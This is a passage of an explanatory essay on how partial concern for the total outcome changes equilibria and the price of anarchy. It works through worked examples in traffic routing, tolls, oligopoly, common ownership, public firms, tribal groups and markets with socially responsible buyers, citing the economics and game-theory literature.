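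Whether some partial weight is enough depends on the ratio of an agent's gain to the harm to others as a tempting move away from the optimum gets smaller. In the shipping example, this ratio approaches 1/3, and any weight of at least 1/3 deters every such move. If the ratio approaches 1, no partial weight is enough. The ratio can approach 1 in two ways.

The best total outcome can be a smooth peak inside the range of choices, as in the commons. Because the total is flat there, an agent's gain from a very small move nearly equals the harm to others. An agent who gives the total only partial weight therefore still has an incentive to move, unless selfish agents would already stay at that optimum. This suggests that partial weight rarely removes the whole loss when payoffs are smooth and the best choices are not at a limit. *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (Dubey, 1983) showed that games with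 smooth payoffs generally have inefficient equilibria, and giving everyone a partial weight only replaces one set of smooth payoffs with another.

The other is a sudden jump in payoffs. The optimum of the contest is zero effort, the lowest level possible, and the total falls in proportion to effort. If neither contestant spends anything, each has an even chance of winning. But if one then makes even the smallest effort, that contestant wins the prize for certain, gaining almost V/2 while the other loses V/2. An optimum at the limit of the range therefore guarantees that some partial weight is enough only if small moves also bring small gains.

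A jump in payoffs can even prevent partial weight from reducing the loss at all. In the price competition that Apt and Schäfer analyze, two firms with equal costs sell the same product, and the one with the lower price gets all the customers. If the total is the firms' combined profit, it is highest when both charge the monopoly price and split the market. Each could then take the other's half by charging slightly less. The next table compares this game with the others.

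| Share of the selfish loss that remains | r = 1/4 | r = 1/2 | r = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons, 2 players | 48% | 18% | 4% |
| Commons, 10 players | 39% | 13% | 2% |
| Contest | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Shipping | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Price competition | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The commons, the contest and price competition all have an infinite selfishness level, but partial weight affects them very differently. In the contest, payoffs jump only at zero effort. Once both contestants are exerting some effort, a small increase changes their chances only slightly, and a higher weight leads them to settle on less effort. In price competition, payoffs jump at every price above cost. A firm that undercuts its rival by a cent gains half of the market's profit, and the rival loses the same amount. Even at r = 0.99, the firm's gain outweighs the part of the rival's loss that it counts if the price cut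 is small enough, so the firms undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

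## Traffic made up of many small drivers

In the shipping example, each player controlled a third of the freight. On a city's roads, each driver is a tiny part of the traffic, so researchers often model traffic as a continuous flow of infinitely many drivers. In this model, increasing everyone's weight on the total never makes traffic worse, and if everyone gives the total weight r, the average travel time is at most 1/r times the lowest possible.

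### How one driver delays the others

Each driver has a trip to make and chooses a route. The delay on a road, d(x), depends on the share x of all drivers who use it. The total is the sum of all drivers' travel times and excludes effects on other people, such as noise for residents. Because the number of trips is fixed, minimizing the total is equivalent to minimizing the average travel time.

It isn't obvious how to apply the weight, because a single driver has no effect on the average when there are infinitely many. Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, apply it to the marginal delay, which is the extra delay that one more driver causes for the others on the road. A driver with weight r counts each road as costing

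d(x) + r × x × d′(x),

where d′(x) is the rate at which the delay rises with use, and chooses the route with the lowest sum.

Chen and colleagues derive this formula by starting with a finite number of drivers and letting the number grow. Suppose a road takes x hours when a fraction x of a city's drivers use it, and 500 of the city's 1,000 drivers do. One more driver delays each of the 500 by 3.6 seconds, or 30 minutes in total. In a city of a million drivers, each delay is a thousand times smaller, but a thousand times as many drivers are delayed, so the total is still 30 minutes. That is negligible compared with the city's total travel time, but not compared with the added driver's own travel time.

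Drivers who looked only at the city's average would therefore see no reason to change their route. Chen and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to act considerately when they ask what would happen if everyone did the same. But the formula does not depend on this reasoning, since a driver can cause half an hour of delay in total even if none of the people delayed notice their share.

### Two roads

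Suppose that one road always takes an hour, and another takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, because it is never slower, and everyone's trip takes an hour. A driver with weight r counts the second road as x + rx hours, so traffic settles where (1 + r)x = 1. The share on the second road is then 1/(1 + r), and the average time is

x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = 1 − r/(1 + r)².

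| Weight r | Share on the second road | Average time (hours) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.917 | 33% |
| 1/4 | 80% | 0.840 | 64% |
| 1/2 | 67% | 0.778 | 89% |
| 3/4 | 57% | 0.755 | 98% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.750 | 100% |

At r = 1/2, two-thirds of the drivers finish in 40 minutes and the rest still take an hour. A driver on the slow road could save 20 minutes by switching, but would delay others by 40 minutes in total. Because the driver gives that delay half weight, it cancels the 20 minutes saved.

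The second road saves each of its users 1 − x hours compared with the slow road, so it is a commons with infinitely many users. At each weight, the share of the loss that remains is therefore the same as in a very large commons.

A similar calculation applies to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) illustrates it with two routes, each made up of one road that takes an hour and one that takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, in opposite orders. Drivers split evenly, and each trip takes an hour and a half. A new link between the midpoints, which takes no time to cross, then lets drivers use both of the x-hour roads. Selfish drivers all take the link, and their trips now take two hours. At r = 1/2, only a third of drivers take it, and the average trip is about 1.56 hours, so the link adds about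 3 minutes instead of 30.

If the link takes 15 minutes to cross, half of the selfish drivers still use it, and the average trip takes 105 minutes. At r = 1/2, nobody uses it, and the average falls to the optimum of 90 minutes. As in the shipping example, the optimum is at the limit of the range, so partial weight is enough to reach it.

### The worst case when delays are linear

The two-road example is the worst case for selfish drivers when each road's delay is linear, meaning a fixed delay plus one proportional to its traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that selfish drivers in such networks take at most 4/3 of the optimal time, and the two-road example reaches that limit with a ratio of 1 to 0.75.

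For drivers with weight r, the worst case has a slower alternative. Suppose that the fixed road takes 1 + r hours instead of one. If everyone is on the other road, each driver counts it as 1 + r hours too, so nobody has a reason to leave, and the average time is one hour. The average would be lowest if a share (1 + r)/2 used that road, which gives

(1 + r) − (1 + r)²/4 = (3 + 2r − r²)/4.

The ratio of the equilibrium to the optimum is therefore 4/(3 + 2r − r²). It falls from 1.333 for selfish drivers to 1.164 at r = 1/4, 1.067 at r = 1/2 and 1.016 at r = 3/4. Chen and colleagues prove that no network with linear delays has a higher ratio, however many roads, origins and destinations it has.

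A weight of 1/2 does not reduce the loss in every network. When the fixed road takes an hour and a half, all drivers take the other road at every weight from 0 to 1/2, and their average time is 6.7 percent above the optimum. The worst-case ratio falls because partial weight reduces the larger losses in other networks, such as the 33 percent loss in the original two-road example.

Milchtaich proves that within a single network, a higher weight never raises the average travel time if the marginal contribution of traffic to total travel time rises with use on every road. The average time falls whenever the higher weight changes the traffic pattern. There is also only one equilibrium pattern at each weight, so the price of anarchy equals the price of stability. Neither result holds in general for games with a few large players, where concern for others can sustain bad equilibria.

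### A guarantee for any network

The 1/r guarantee does not require linear delays. It applies to any road layout and any mix of trips, provided that

- all drivers have the same weight r, which is above 0;
- the delay on a road never falls as traffic increases;
- the total time spent on a road, x × d(x), is a convex function of its traffic, so each additional driver adds at least as much to it as the one before.

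Chen and colleagues give a short proof. Imagine adding drivers to a road one by one. Each adds their own delay to the total, plus the extra delay for those already there. Summing these contributions over all roads gives the total travel time, C. Now make the same sum, but count only r times the extra delays, and call the result Φ. Each driver contributes at least r times as much to Φ as to C, and at most the same amount, so for any traffic pattern

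rC ≤ Φ ≤ C.

The equilibrium is the pattern with the lowest Φ. Φ works like the potential function of a finite congestion game, except that it falls when a driver makes a switch they prefer. Convexity ensures that traffic cannot get stuck anywhere else. Φ is therefore no higher at the equilibrium than at the optimum, and

C at equilibrium ≤ (Φ at equilibrium)/r ≤ (Φ at optimum)/r ≤ (C at optimum)/r.

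At r = 1/2, drivers take at most twice the optimal time, and at r = 0.1 at most ten times. No such limit exists for selfish drivers. Roughgarden and Tardos show that their average time can be any multiple of the optimum when delays rise steeply enough. Their general guarantee is instead that selfish drivers' total time is at most what twice as much traffic would need under the best routing.

### Steep delays

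Suppose the second road takes x to the power k hours instead of x hours, while the other road still takes an hour. If k is large, the second road is fast until nearly everyone uses it. Selfish drivers still all take it and spend an hour, but if a few of them took the other road, the rest would have a very short trip. As k increases, the optimal average travel time approaches zero.

Partial weight changes this considerably. The table gives the worst-case ratio of average travel time to the optimal average when delays are polynomials with no negative coefficients. The ratios come from an exact formula that Milchtaich reports.

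| Highest power of x | r = 0 | r = 1/4 | r = 1/2 | r = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 1.37 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 3.51 | 1.51 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| No limit | Unbounded | 1.68 | 1.18 | 1.04 |

The bottom row is 1/(r(1 − ln r)). Chen and colleagues stated that the ratio approaches 1/r for high powers, which would be 2 at r = 1/2, but Milchtaich points out that this is wrong. The guarantee still holds, and partial weight works better for polynomial delays than they thought.

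The ratio can approach 1/r if delays rise even more abruptly. Suppose a bridge has no delay until 99 percent of drivers use it, after which the delay rises steadily to an hour when everyone does. The only alternative is a detour of 51 hours. If everyone is on the bridge, one driver's presence adds 100 hours in all to the others' travel time. At r = 1/2, the driver counts 50 of these hours plus their own hour, which equals the 51 hours of the detour, so everyone stays. If one percent of the drivers took the detour, the average travel time would be 0.51 hours instead of one, so the ratio is about 1.96.

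This case depends on the extremely long detour. If the detour takes two hours, selfish drivers still all use the bridge and spend an hour, while the best possible average is about 72 seconds. A weight of 0.03 is then enough to reach that optimum, because each driver who pushes traffic above 99 percent delays the others by about 99 hours in total, and 3 percent of that is more than the two hours the detour takes. Even a small weight on the total outcome can therefore recover nearly all of a large loss caused by slightly too many selfish drivers using a road.

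Actual road networks usually have less inefficiency to remove than these worst cases. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2020), in *When is selfish routing bad?*, note that empirical studies find a price of anarchy close to 1 in both light and heavy traffic. But they also prove that even in a simple network with three roads, the ratio can stay above 1 by some fixed amount at every level of traffic.

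### Charging drivers who do not care

As in the general model, a driver with weight r chooses the same routes as a selfish driver who is charged r times the harm to others. Here the full charge is the marginal-cost toll, which is x × d′(x) converted into money. Meir and Parkes (2014), in *Playing the Wrong Game*, therefore treat altruism and sensitivity to tolls as a single case.

All the results above thus apply to drivers who care only about themselves, if they pay the right toll. With linear delays, half the full toll keeps the average time within 6.7 percent of the optimum. If political opposition prevents a planner from charging the full toll, a lower one could still provide most of the benefit.

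A toll does distribute the gain differently. In the two-road example, half the full toll is equivalent to 20 minutes. The trip on the faster road takes 40 minutes, so time and toll together come to an hour, the same as when there was no toll. Drivers on the slow road also still spend an hour. The whole improvement, about 13 minutes per driver on average, goes to whoever collects the toll, so drivers benefit only if they get the money back or it pays for something they value. When drivers themselves give weight to the total travel time, those on the faster road keep the 20 minutes they save.

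The equivalence also requires the toll to vary with traffic. Suppose the planner instead charges a constant toll worth 15 minutes, half of the 30-minute full toll at the optimum. Three-quarters of the drivers then use the faster road and the average time is 0.8125 hours, which closes 75 percent of the gap instead of 89 percent. Drivers must also value time equally (Brown, 2020, *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*), because otherwise the same toll corresponds to different weights for different drivers.

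If drivers already have some concern for each other, the right toll depends on whether they consider only each other's delays or also the money that others receive from the toll. Suppose they have a weight of 1/2. If they consider only delays, half the full toll leads to the optimum. The full toll would make them act as if their weight were 1.5, and too few would use the faster road: 40 percent instead of 50, for an average of 0.76 hours. This overshoot does little harm, since a bound from Meir and Parkes implies that the average is at most 4.2 percent above the optimum in any network with linear delays. If the drivers also count the toll as a gain to the people who receive it, paying it bothers them only half as much, so the full toll leads exactly to the optimum.

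## Whose gains count in the total

The total in the traffic models counts drivers but not residents who put up with the noise. In a market, leaving out a group can cause partial weight to make the overall outcome worse. For example, firms that care about each other's profits but not about their customers produce less and charge more than selfish firms.

### Two firms and their buyers

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $40 a unit, and each decides how much to produce. The price is $250 minus Q, the total number of units they sell. This is Cournot competition with linear demand. Buyers take the price as given and gain the difference between what a unit is worth to them and what they pay. This gain falls steadily from about Q dollars for the buyer who values the product most to zero for the last buyer, so buyers gain Q²/2 in total. The overall surplus, which is profits plus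 buyers' gains, peaks at $22,050 when the firms together make 210 units and the price equals the unit cost.

If a firm that makes q units adds one more, the price falls by a dollar. The firm earns 210 − Q on the extra unit and loses q on the units it was already selling. The other firm loses Q − q, and buyers save Q.

If only profits count, the extra unit therefore harms others by Q − q. If buyers count too, it benefits others by Q − (Q − q) = q, because the lower price only moves money from firms to buyers, and some of that money comes from the firm itself. Concern for others discourages production under the narrow total and encourages it under the wide one. A firm with weight r stops expanding when

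- 210 − Q − q − r(Q − q) = 0, if it counts only profits;
- 210 − Q − q + rq = 0, if it counts profits and buyers' gains.

With n identical firms, each makes 210/(n + 1 + r(n − 1)) units under the narrow total and 210/(n + 1 − r) under the wide one. The share of the overall surplus that goes to waste is (1 − Q/210)². For two firms, this gives:

| | Output | Price | Profits | Buyers' gains | Surplus lost |
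|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 140 | $110 | $9,800 | $9,800 | 11.1% |
| r = 1/2, profits only | 120 | $130 | $10,800 | $7,200 | 18.4% |
| r = 1, profits only | 105 | $145 | $11,025 | $5,513 | 25.0% |
| r = 1/2, profits and buyers | 168 | $82 | $7,056 | $14,112 | 4.0% |
| r = 1, profits and buyers | 210 | $40 | $0 | $22,050 | 0% |

With a weight of 1/2, the firms gain $1,000 and buyers lose $2,600. The firms' gain is 82 percent of what they lose by competing, so the weight works well if only profits count. The share is the same in the two-player commons because the algebra is the same. At full weight, the firms act as a monopoly.

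Adding competitors does little to reduce this waste. Ten selfish firms waste only 0.8 percent of the surplus, but ten firms that give each rival's profit a weight of 1/2 waste 12.6 percent. As the number of firms grows, the waste at that weight approaches 11.1 percent, the same as with two selfish firms. If the ten firms also count buyers' gains, they waste about 0.2 percent.

Firms could also give rivals and buyers different weights. With two firms, if the weight on buyers is half the weight on the rival, output stays at the level selfish firms would choose. Any higher weight on buyers raises output above that level.

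### An optimum that leaves out buyers

Apt and Schäfer's infinite selfishness levels for Cournot competition and price (Bertrand) competition depend on a total that counts only the firms' profits. The optimum in both games is therefore the monopoly outcome, and they note that the Cournot price is higher at this optimum than in equilibrium. An infinite selfishness level here means that firms cannot sustain a perfect cartel unless they value each other's profits as much as their own, which benefits buyers.

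When the total includes buyers' gains, the price war between selfish firms is efficient even though it wipes out their profits, so the selfishness level of price competition falls from infinity to zero. In Cournot competition, the selfishness level stays infinite because the surplus is flat at its peak, like the total in the commons, but the remaining loss is small, as the table shows.

### Firms with the same shareholders

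Firms may weigh their rivals' profits because their shareholders also own shares in those rivals, which economists call common ownership. *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (2022), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that maximizing shareholder value then means maximizing some combination of the firm's own profits and its rivals'. Common ownership has become more relevant over the last three decades, as a few large institutional investors have held a growing share of US corporate equity (Ederer and Pellegrino, *A Tale of Two Networks*).

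In models of common ownership, the weight on a rival's profit plays the same role as r in the profits-only case. However, the prediction of lower output depends on what firms can choose. If firms also design their products, they can soften competition by making the products less alike instead of producing less. *Characteristics Design* (2026) finds that the overall effect on output and welfare is then ambiguous in theory.

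The empirical dispute began in 2014, when José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu circulated a paper finding that common ownership was probably raising airline ticket prices (Tecu 2021). O'Brien (2019) objected that the work had not identified a causal effect, and that nobody had established how shareholdings translate into control over a firm's decisions.

Another objection concerns the measure of common ownership, which combines shareholdings with the airlines' market shares. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone used a placebo measure, meant to hold market shares fixed, to argue that the correlation with prices came from market shares and not from ownership. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu reply in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"* that the placebo is itself strongly negatively correlated with market shares. If so, the placebo test fails to separate the two explanations,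 but that alone does not show that common ownership raises prices.

More recent work on airlines suggests that the breadth of the owners' holdings matters. Azar and Vives (2025) find that fares rise as airlines share more owners with each other, but fall as they share more owners with firms in other industries. Common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index-fund managers, is associated with lower fares, while common ownership by other shareholders is associated with higher fares. This fits the arithmetic of the two totals, because an investor who owns hotels as well as airlines gains when cheap flights bring more guests. An airline that serves this investor therefore has a reason to count some of the gains that lower fares bring outside the airline industry.

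Evidence has also accumulated outside the airline industry. Ederer and Tecu (2025), in *Common Ownership*, review studies of airlines, banking, pharmaceuticals and venture capital, and report evidence that common ownership can raise prices and reduce entry. Tecu also co-wrote the original airline paper. In pharmaceuticals, a generic drug maker that enters a market takes profits from the brand-name firm. According to the American Economic Association's summary of a study published in November 2025, a one-standard-deviation increase in common ownership between the two firms makes entry about 15 percent less likely. At the highest level of common ownership observed, the predicted number of entrants falls by nearly half.

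Abraham, Ederer and Marvao (2026), in *Common Ownership and Collusion*, link higher weights on rivals' profits to cartel participation and longer-lasting cartels. The link is concentrated in pairs where the firm that weighs its rival's profits joins a cartel and the rival does not. Common ownership seems to accompany a firm's own collusion but substitute for its rival's. These studies make it more plausible that common ownership softens competition in some markets. The weak point in reading any of them as a measurement of r is still the channel from shareholders to managers, which O'Brien questioned.

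### One firm that weighs welfare

In a mixed oligopoly, a state-owned firm competes with private ones. It counts buyers' gains, but its rivals count only their own profits. In *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, De Fraja and Delbono (1989) showed that if there are enough private firms, a public firm that wants to maximize welfare does best by maximizing its own profit. They called this result "rather paradoxical" in an earlier version, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Welfare Maximizing Oligopolist* (1986).

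Their model assumes that all firms choose output at the same time, that demand is linear, and that each firm's marginal cost rises with its output. Suppose that the price is $210 minus total output, and that a firm's marginal cost in dollars equals the number of units it makes. There are three private firms and one public firm. (Fixed costs don't affect the comparison, since the number of firms is the same throughout.)

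If the public firm maximizes the overall surplus, it expands until its marginal cost equals the price. It makes 60 units, each private firm makes 30, and the price is $60. If all four firms maximize profit, each makes 35 units and the price is $70. Buyers prefer the lower price, but the overall surplus is $17,100 when the public firm maximizes it and $17,150 when all four firms maximize profit.

The harm comes from higher production costs, because the public firm makes too much. Its last unit costs $60, while a private firm could make another for $30. Private firms hold back because extra output would lower the price of everything they sell. They hold back further when the public firm expands, by 0.6 units for each unit it adds in this example. Total output still rises, so buyers benefit. *Alternative Objectives in an Oligopoly Model* (Cornes and Itaya, 2016) shows that total output rises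 under much more general conditions when one firm's objective leads it to produce more.

If the public firm makes one unit less, it saves $60. The private firms make 0.6 units more, at a cost of about $18, and buyers lose 0.4 units worth about $24, so the surplus rises by about $18. Each unit the public firm adds displaces a third of a unit of private output when it has one private rival and 0.83 units when it has ten.

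This also explains why an intermediate weight can be best. At r = 1, a small cut in the public firm's output has almost no direct effect on the surplus, but it leads rivals to expand, and their extra output is worth more than it costs to produce, so the surplus rises. At r = 0, all firms are alike and price exceeds marginal cost everywhere. If the public firm then makes one more unit, it displaces less than one unit of equally valuable private output, so the surplus again rises. The best weight must therefore lie between 0 and 1.

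Matsumura (1998), in *Partial privatization in mixed duopoly*, reached this conclusion for one public and one private firm "under moderate conditions". In this literature, a government that sells some of its shares makes the public firm maximize a mix of profit and welfare, which amounts to a partial weight r on a total that includes buyers. For n private rivals and a marginal cost of c dollars per unit of output, Matsumura and Okamura (2009), in *Competition and Privatization Policy*, give a formula that implies a best weight of

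(c + 1)² ÷ ((c + 1)² + nc).

With c = 1, as in the example, this is 4/(4 + n). The next table compares the losses as shares of the highest attainable surplus.

| Private rivals | Loss at r = 0 | Loss at r = 1 | Best weight | Loss at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25% | 4.00% | 0.80 | 3.57% |
| 2 | 4.00% | 3.70% | 0.67 | 3.03% |
| 3 | 2.78% | 3.06% | 0.57 | 2.34% |
| 10 | 0.59% | 0.93% | 0.29 | 0.58% |

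A public firm that puts full weight on welfare does more harm than a selfish one only when it has three or more rivals, and the difference is at most about half a percent of the surplus. With a single rival, any substantial weight on welfare achieves most of the benefit.

The rivals' motives also affect the best weight. If each firm's profit motive includes a weight of 1/2 on the other's profit, as it might under common ownership, the best weight on welfare falls from 0.80 to 0.60 under Matsumura and Okamura's formula for one private rival. A rival that restricts its output more has a lower marginal cost, so moving production to it saves more. If the firms instead want to outperform each other, the best weight rises.

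Several of the assumptions matter a great deal. In a survey of the field, Poyago-Theotoky (2024), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, works through what happens when they change:

- If every firm has the same constant marginal cost, a welfare-maximizing public firm supplies the whole market at cost, private firms produce nothing, and the outcome is efficient.
- If marginal costs are constant but the public firm's is higher, it can do harm even with one rival. Suppose the price is $100 minus output, the public firm's unit cost is $20 and the private firm's is zero. The surplus is $3,600 if the public firm maximizes welfare and $3,800 if it maximizes profit.
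- If the public firm commits to its output before the others choose theirs, it can allow for their response, so maximizing welfare never does worse than maximizing profit.
- If private domestic firms can enter freely, full weight on welfare is best again, as Matsumura and Kanda showed in 2005.

*Partial Privatization in Mixed Duopoly: Comparing Cournot and Stackelberg Models* reports that an intermediate weight can still be best even when the public firm moves first, if the government values buyers' gains above profits. The case for restraint therefore depends mainly on rivals whose responses the public firm cannot plan for.

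### Concern that stops at the edge of the group

Firms that weigh only each other's profits are one example of a group whose members ignore outsiders. Han, Soloviev and Wang (2019), in *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare*, study populations divided entirely into such groups, which they call tribes. Each player gives full weight to members of their own tribe and none to anyone else. The total still counts everybody. The table gives the price of anarchy for five classes of games.

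| Game | Selfish players | Full weight on everyone | Full weight on own tribe only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two clubs | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Choosing among k clubs | k | k | 2k − 1 |
| Dividing effort among relationships, additive rewards | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dividing effort among relationships, convex rewards | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Choosing routes with linear delays, finitely many drivers | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

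In every row, the worst equilibrium among tribes is worse than among selfish players and worse than among players who care about everyone.

In the club game, people enjoy their friends' company only if they join the same club, so it is best for everyone to join one club. Suppose that two members of the red tribe are in one club and two members of the blue tribe are in the other. Members of the same tribe get 1 each from being together. Each person also has a friend in the other tribe, and the two friends would get 2 each from being together. The total is 4, but it would be 12 if all four joined the same club. A selfish red player would switch clubs, gaining 2 and losing 1. A tribal red player also counts the 1 that the other red player would lose but ignores the 2 that the blue friend would gain, so switching brings no net benefit.

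Han and colleagues consider only full weight within the tribe, but their proof extends easily to partial weight. If players give fellow members a weight of r and outsiders none, the price of anarchy for two clubs is 2 + r, which rises from 2 for selfish players to 3 at full weight. If players give everyone the same weight, the price of anarchy stays at 2.

Tribal drivers can likewise refuse a switch that would shorten both their own trip and the total travel time. Suppose a trip takes two minutes per driver on one road and one minute per driver on another. Each road has one red and one blue driver, so trips take four minutes on the slower road and two on the faster one. If the red driver on the slower road switches, that driver saves one minute and the blue driver left behind saves two. The two drivers already on the faster road each lose a minute, so the total falls by one minute. But one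 red driver saves a minute and the other loses one, so the red drivers' combined time is unchanged and the driver has no reason to switch. Han and colleagues build their worst case by linking many such choices.

When people divide effort among relationships and the rewards add up, selfishness causes no loss in the total. Suppose a person can help either an outsider, which brings each of them 2, or a fellow member, which brings each of them 1.5. A selfish person helps the outsider, for a total of 4. A person who gives fellow members' gains a weight above 1/3, and outsiders' gains none, helps the fellow member instead, and the total falls to 3. A small weight on outsiders' gains can prevent this. If fellow members' gains have a weight of 1/2, the person helps the outsider as long as outsiders' gains have a weight above 1/8.

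## Large markets, where one buyer or investor barely affects the total

A firm with one or two rivals can move the market price, so concern for others can easily change what it does. One shopper among millions seems unable to move the price, and economists usually assume that small buyers are price takers, who treat prices as fixed. Whether giving weight to the total outcome still changes their behavior depends on whether their purchases affect others only through prices or also through direct harm, such as pollution.

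### When purchases do no direct harm

In *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009) study price-taking consumers who may care about what others consume or can afford, and ask when these consumers buy exactly what selfish ones would.

The required condition is separability, which means that how a person ranks bundles of goods for their own use does not depend on what others have. Someone who buys a bigger car only because the neighbors did does not have separable preferences. A weighted sum of one's own and others' satisfaction is separable. If prices and other people's purchases are fixed, nothing a person buys changes others' satisfaction, so they choose the same goods at r = 0.9 as at r = 0.

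Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that separability is sufficient for this and, if demand varies smoothly with prices and income, also necessary. When everyone's preferences are separable and everyone always wants more for themselves, the economy has the same equilibria as one of selfish people, so no one can tell from market behavior whether people care about each other.

This result doesn't depend much on prices being fixed. An extra purchase raises the price slightly, but other buyers lose about as much as sellers gain. Only a person who cares more about one side, such as poor buyers, has a reason to consider the price change.

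People with social preferences do not always act as if selfish in large markets. Heidhues and Riedel (2007), in *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?*, find that such people typically do not act as if selfish under uncertainty, and that their concern for others affects demand when there are public goods. The exception for uncertainty does not apply to a person who maximizes the expected value of the weighted sum, because that person still can't change the part that belongs to others. Public goods remain an exception because paying for one benefits others directly.

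### A transfer that nobody makes alone

Two classical theorems describe how well competitive markets work. According to the first, every equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no feasible change would benefit someone without hurting someone else. According to the second, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade.

Both welfare theorems still hold if efficiency refers only to people's satisfaction from their own consumption. If it refers to their full preferences, including their concern for others, the first fails. Dufwenberg and colleagues show that the second survives as long as any additional resources could be shared out in a way that everyone prefers. This condition holds for any positive r, because everyone then welcomes everyone else's gains, but it can fail under strong spite. For example, if two people each give the other's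 satisfaction a weight of minus two, throwing all the goods away is efficient, but this doesn't happen in any market equilibrium.

To see why the first theorem fails, suppose that 1,000 rich people have $10,000 each, 1,000 poor people have $100 each, and satisfaction is the square root of a person's money. Another dollar adds about 0.005 to a rich person's satisfaction and 0.05 to a poor person's. A rich person is therefore willing to give a dollar away only if r exceeds about 1/10.

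If all the rich people give a dollar, each to a different poor person, each giver still loses 0.005, but everyone else together gains about 45. Every rich person prefers this to no giving if the weight r exceeds about 1/9,000. At any weight between 1/9,000 and 1/10, everyone favors the joint transfer, but nobody gives alone. Dufwenberg and colleagues give a similar example with three people and conclude that only binding coordination among willing givers can guarantee efficiency.

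### Buying less of a harmful good

If a purchase harms others directly, a small buyer who cares about them has a reason to buy less, just as a considerate driver has a reason to avoid a crowded road. But in a market, other people respond when the buyer buys less. In *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024) work out how much of the effect of buying less remains after that response.

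Suppose that someone gives up 10 kilograms of beef a year. The price then falls until supply equals demand again. If each cent off the price leads farmers to produce 3,000 kilograms less and other buyers to eat 2,000 kilograms more, it has to fall by 0.002 cents. Output drops by 6 kilograms, and other people eat the remaining 4. The share of the person's cut that reaches output is

supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response),

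or 60 percent here. As with the delay that one driver causes, size makes no difference: in a larger market the price moves less, but more people respond. The change in price is thus too small to matter for the buyer's own bill but not for the buyer's effect on others. Kaufmann and colleagues criticize earlier models, including that of Dufwenberg and colleagues, for treating other people's purchases as fixed along with the price.

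Suppose also that each kilogram of beef does $5 of harm. A buyer who gives this harm a weight of 1/2 acts as if beef cost $1.50 more per kilogram. The figure would be $2.50 if nobody else responded. Even a buyer who gives the harm full weight acts as if beef cost only $3 more, while the social optimum requires $5. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that people eat too much even if they care about the harm as much as a social planner would.

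This conclusion depends on what buyers count. In the model, they care about the harm from other people's beef but not about other people's enjoyment of it. If everyone is holding back, an extra kilogram is worth more to other buyers than it costs, and leaving it to them is another benefit of abstaining. A buyer who gives weight r to the whole total, including that enjoyment, acts as if beef cost an extra

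r × 0.6 × $5 ÷ (1 − 0.4r),

which reaches $5 at r = 1. The table shows how much of the loss remains if supply and demand are linear and all buyers reason in the same way.

| Share of the selfish loss that remains | r = 1/4 | r = 1/2 | r = 3/4 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers overlook others' response | 56% | 25% | 6% | 0% |
| Buyers foresee it and count only the harm | 72% | 49% | 30% | 16% |
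| Buyers foresee it and count the whole total | 69% | 39% | 13% | 0% |

Buyers who wrongly believe that their restraint lowers output one for one do the most good. This belief is common. Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed 2,000 US consumers in 2023, and 54 percent expected a change in their own consumption to change the world's consumption by the same amount. Another 38 percent expected a smaller effect, and most of those expected none. Respondents' motives fit the model better than their beliefs did. Half would pay to reduce their own contribution to a harm only if this reduced the overall harm. These questions were hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence of how much people would really pay.

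The offset is larger when producers cannot easily adjust, and it can be complete when a clean product competes with a dirty one. Suppose green and brown electricity are equally useful and everyone else buys whichever is cheaper. Their prices are then equal, and a person who switches to green power pushes someone else to brown. Pollution stays the same, so even a concerned buyer has no reason to pay extra. Kaufmann and colleagues show that this outcome is always an equilibrium in their model, and the only one if the two products differ little in harm.

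Second-hand goods raise a related problem. In *Social Responsibility in Secondary Markets*, Kaufmann, Kornemann and Kőszegi find that responsible buyers can save used goods from disposal, but that the chance to buy them can raise these buyers' demand.

Government policy also affects the offset. If a binding cap fixes total output, others consume whatever one person gives up, so restraint does not lower the total. Under a tax, restraint can still lower it, so concerned buyers consume less under a tax than under a cap with the same fee per unit. They can instead consume less under the cap if the country imports from dirtier producers that the policy does not cover, because more of a buyer's restraint then reduces those producers' output.

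### Selling shares or voting them

Investors who sell their shares in a polluting firm also set off a response, because the lower price attracts other investors. But shareholders can vote as well. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling with voting in a model where a dirty firm does harm worth h and can avoid it by spending d. Becoming clean raises the total if h exceeds d.

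They illustrate the vote with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 had to choose between incinerating a toxic substance and releasing it into the Ohio River. DuPont chose to release it, although incineration would have cost $19 million and later estimates from court documents put the harm from pollution at $350 million. The next table shows what weight r would have led a shareholder to vote for incineration.

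| Share of the firm | Own cost | Net gain to everyone else | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $19 million | $350 million | 0.054 |
| 20 percent | $3.8 million | $335 million | 0.011 |
| One hundred-millionth | $0.19 | $331 million | 0.0000000006 |

The smallest stake is that of someone with $500,000 spread across the whole US stock market. (Broccardo and colleagues print a weight a hundred times higher in this case, apparently by a slip, but it would still be tiny.)

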